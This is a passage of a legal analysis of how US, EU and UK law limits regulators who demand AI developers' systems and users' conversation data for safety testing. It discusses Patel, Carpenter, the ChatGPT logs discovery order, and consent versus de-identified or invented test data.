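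A regulator can often avoid the problem by asking the customer instead of the provider. The FTC could demand the budgeting firm's own records, and the user in example A could give her memory to an agency voluntarily. Congress could also write an exception into a federal testing law, but a state could not override the Act. The same prohibition would apply to disclosure to the private verification organisations in the *FRONTIER Act*, because it covers private bodies as well as the government.

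### Administrative searches after *Patel*

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable government searches. Regulators may sometimes search without a criminal warrant if their purpose is something other than ordinary crime control, such as checking that a business follows safety rules. The Supreme Court set a condition for many of these administrative searches in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015).

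Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it.

The condition is not very demanding. An official can issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause, and the business can ask an administrative judge to cancel it. If the owner might tamper with the records, the official may also be able to guard them until the hearing. The Court recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, but said it had identified only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and AI development would also be hard to add,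 at least until the government had regulated it closely for some time.

A power to test AI models would therefore be legally safer if developers could challenge a demand before penalties began. The FTC's existing powers allow this because the agency must ask a court to enforce a demand. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be more vulnerable because of its large daily fines. If the Department of Energy could impose them before any independent review, a developer could cite *Patel*.

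The Court considered only the rights of the hotel owners, not those of the guests. With an AI assistant, the developer is like the hotel owner and the user is like the guest, so a fair hearing for the developer might not protect the user. Under an older rule, people usually lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires a warrant for extended records of a mobile phone's location. A year of private conversations seems at least as revealing as location records, and *Warshak* protects similar content. A demand for the user's own version could therefore be challenged even if the developer did not object.

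### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

OpenAI has had to hand over users' conversations on a much larger scale in a private lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers sued it for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. Each log was a complete conversation, and the sample covered consumer accounts from December 2022 to November 2024.

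OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the conversations connected with the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the case and that handing over the whole sample would invade its users' privacy. The publishers replied that the other conversations mattered too, partly because OpenAI was relying on fair use, a defence that depends on how people use a product and how it affects the market for the original work.

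Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample in November 2025, and refused to reconsider in December. She accepted that users had a privacy interest but found it adequately protected because the sample was a tiny share of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI kept, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the data and how they could use it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding no rule that required Wang to choose the least intrusive form of discovery. The EU's Charter, by contrast, requires the least onerous suitable measure.

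The order does not give a regulator the same right. Discovery requires an existing case, material relevant to a claim or defence, and a judge who can settle objections. The Fourth Amendment's rules on government searches usually do not apply when a private party asks for evidence. A regulator that wants the same logs for a safety evaluation needs a statutory power, must use that power only for its purpose, and must respect the limits on government access. It could use discovery only if it sued the developer, as California's Attorney General might under SB 53.

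The publishers also obtained only text, not a system they could test. A random sample of separate conversations does not recreate the memory an AI system has stored about one person. The sample also excluded business and API customers, so it contained nothing like the insurer's version or the budgeting assistant.

### Limits on regulators' notices in the United Kingdom

UK data protection law still closely resembles the GDPR, so a valid notice from Ofcom or the ICO can give a company a legal ground for handing over personal data. The regulator must also have its own ground, usually that it needs the data for its public functions. For sensitive data, it must meet an extra condition, such as substantial public interest. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with private life to be lawful and proportionate. Ofcom would therefore find it easier to justify a demonstration using a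 fictional teenage user than a demand for a real teenager's conversations.

A company can appeal to a tribunal against an assessment notice from the ICO. It normally need not comply until the tribunal decides, unless the ICO has good reason to treat the matter as urgent. The company can also ask a court to review a notice from Ofcom. ICO staff commit a criminal offence if they disclose confidential information from their work without lawful authority.

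The AI Security Institute has no power to issue notices, so a developer could not justify giving it a real user's memory as a legal obligation. The developer would need another ground, such as the user's consent. A statute giving the Institute a right of access could remove this difficulty, but any demand would still have to be proportionate.

### Consent, de-identified data and invented users

A regulator could try to satisfy these laws by asking for consent, removing identifying details or testing an instance that contains no real person's data. The table shows how each method affects the legal obstacle.

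| Method | EU and UK data protection law | US Stored Communications Act, if it applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| User or customer consents | Provides a ground for using that person's data | Allows the provider to disclose the contents | Other people's data, and the provider's right to refuse |
| De-identified state | Removes the obstacle only if the regulator cannot reasonably identify anyone | Has no clear effect, since the messages are still contents | Risk of re-identification |
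| Test-built instance | Avoids real users' data | The evaluator is the user and can consent | The company's rights over its software and secrets |

Consent works best in example A, but only for the user's own data. Her memory also contains information about her brother, who has not consented. In examples B and C, the insurer and the budgeting firm could agree to reveal their own secrets but could not consent for their policyholders and customers. EU and UK law also require consent to be freely given, which is doubtful if people feel they cannot refuse a public authority. In the United States, consent makes disclosure legal but does not oblige the developer to cooperate.

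Removing names does not necessarily make data anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, replacing their names with numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. A year of conversations with an AI model about a job, a brother and a diet would probably be easier to trace to a person.

Under EU law, the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this in September 2025, in the European Data Protection Supervisor's appeal against a judgment in favour of the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The Board had passed coded comments to a consulting firm. The court held that such data might not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying who wrote the comments, even though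 it remains personal for the organisation that holds the key. This could help a regulator that receives coded memories, but not if the memories themselves reveal who the user is.

De-identification also weakens the case for demanding a real user's version. The regulator's best reason for wanting one is that a version based on invented conversations would not behave the same way. But the more details the developer changes to hide the user, the less the altered version resembles the original, and the harder it is for the regulator to explain why invented data would not be enough.

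A test-built instance removes most of the privacy problem because its user is invented. If an evaluator trained a copy of the insurer's version on invented claims, no policyholder's data or insurer's settlement practices would be at risk. The developer could still object to a demand for its code or memory software, and under *Patel* it should have a chance to do so before it faces a penalty. In example C, the budgeting firm could likewise object to a demand for its instructions and tools.

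Invented data cannot show what happened to a particular person. If the user in example A suffered serious harm after months of advice from the assistant, investigators might need the assistant's memory of her as it stood that day. The case for necessity would then be much stronger in the EU and the UK. In the UK, Ofcom already has a special power to help coroners investigate children's deaths. In the United States, a civil regulator might still need her consent.
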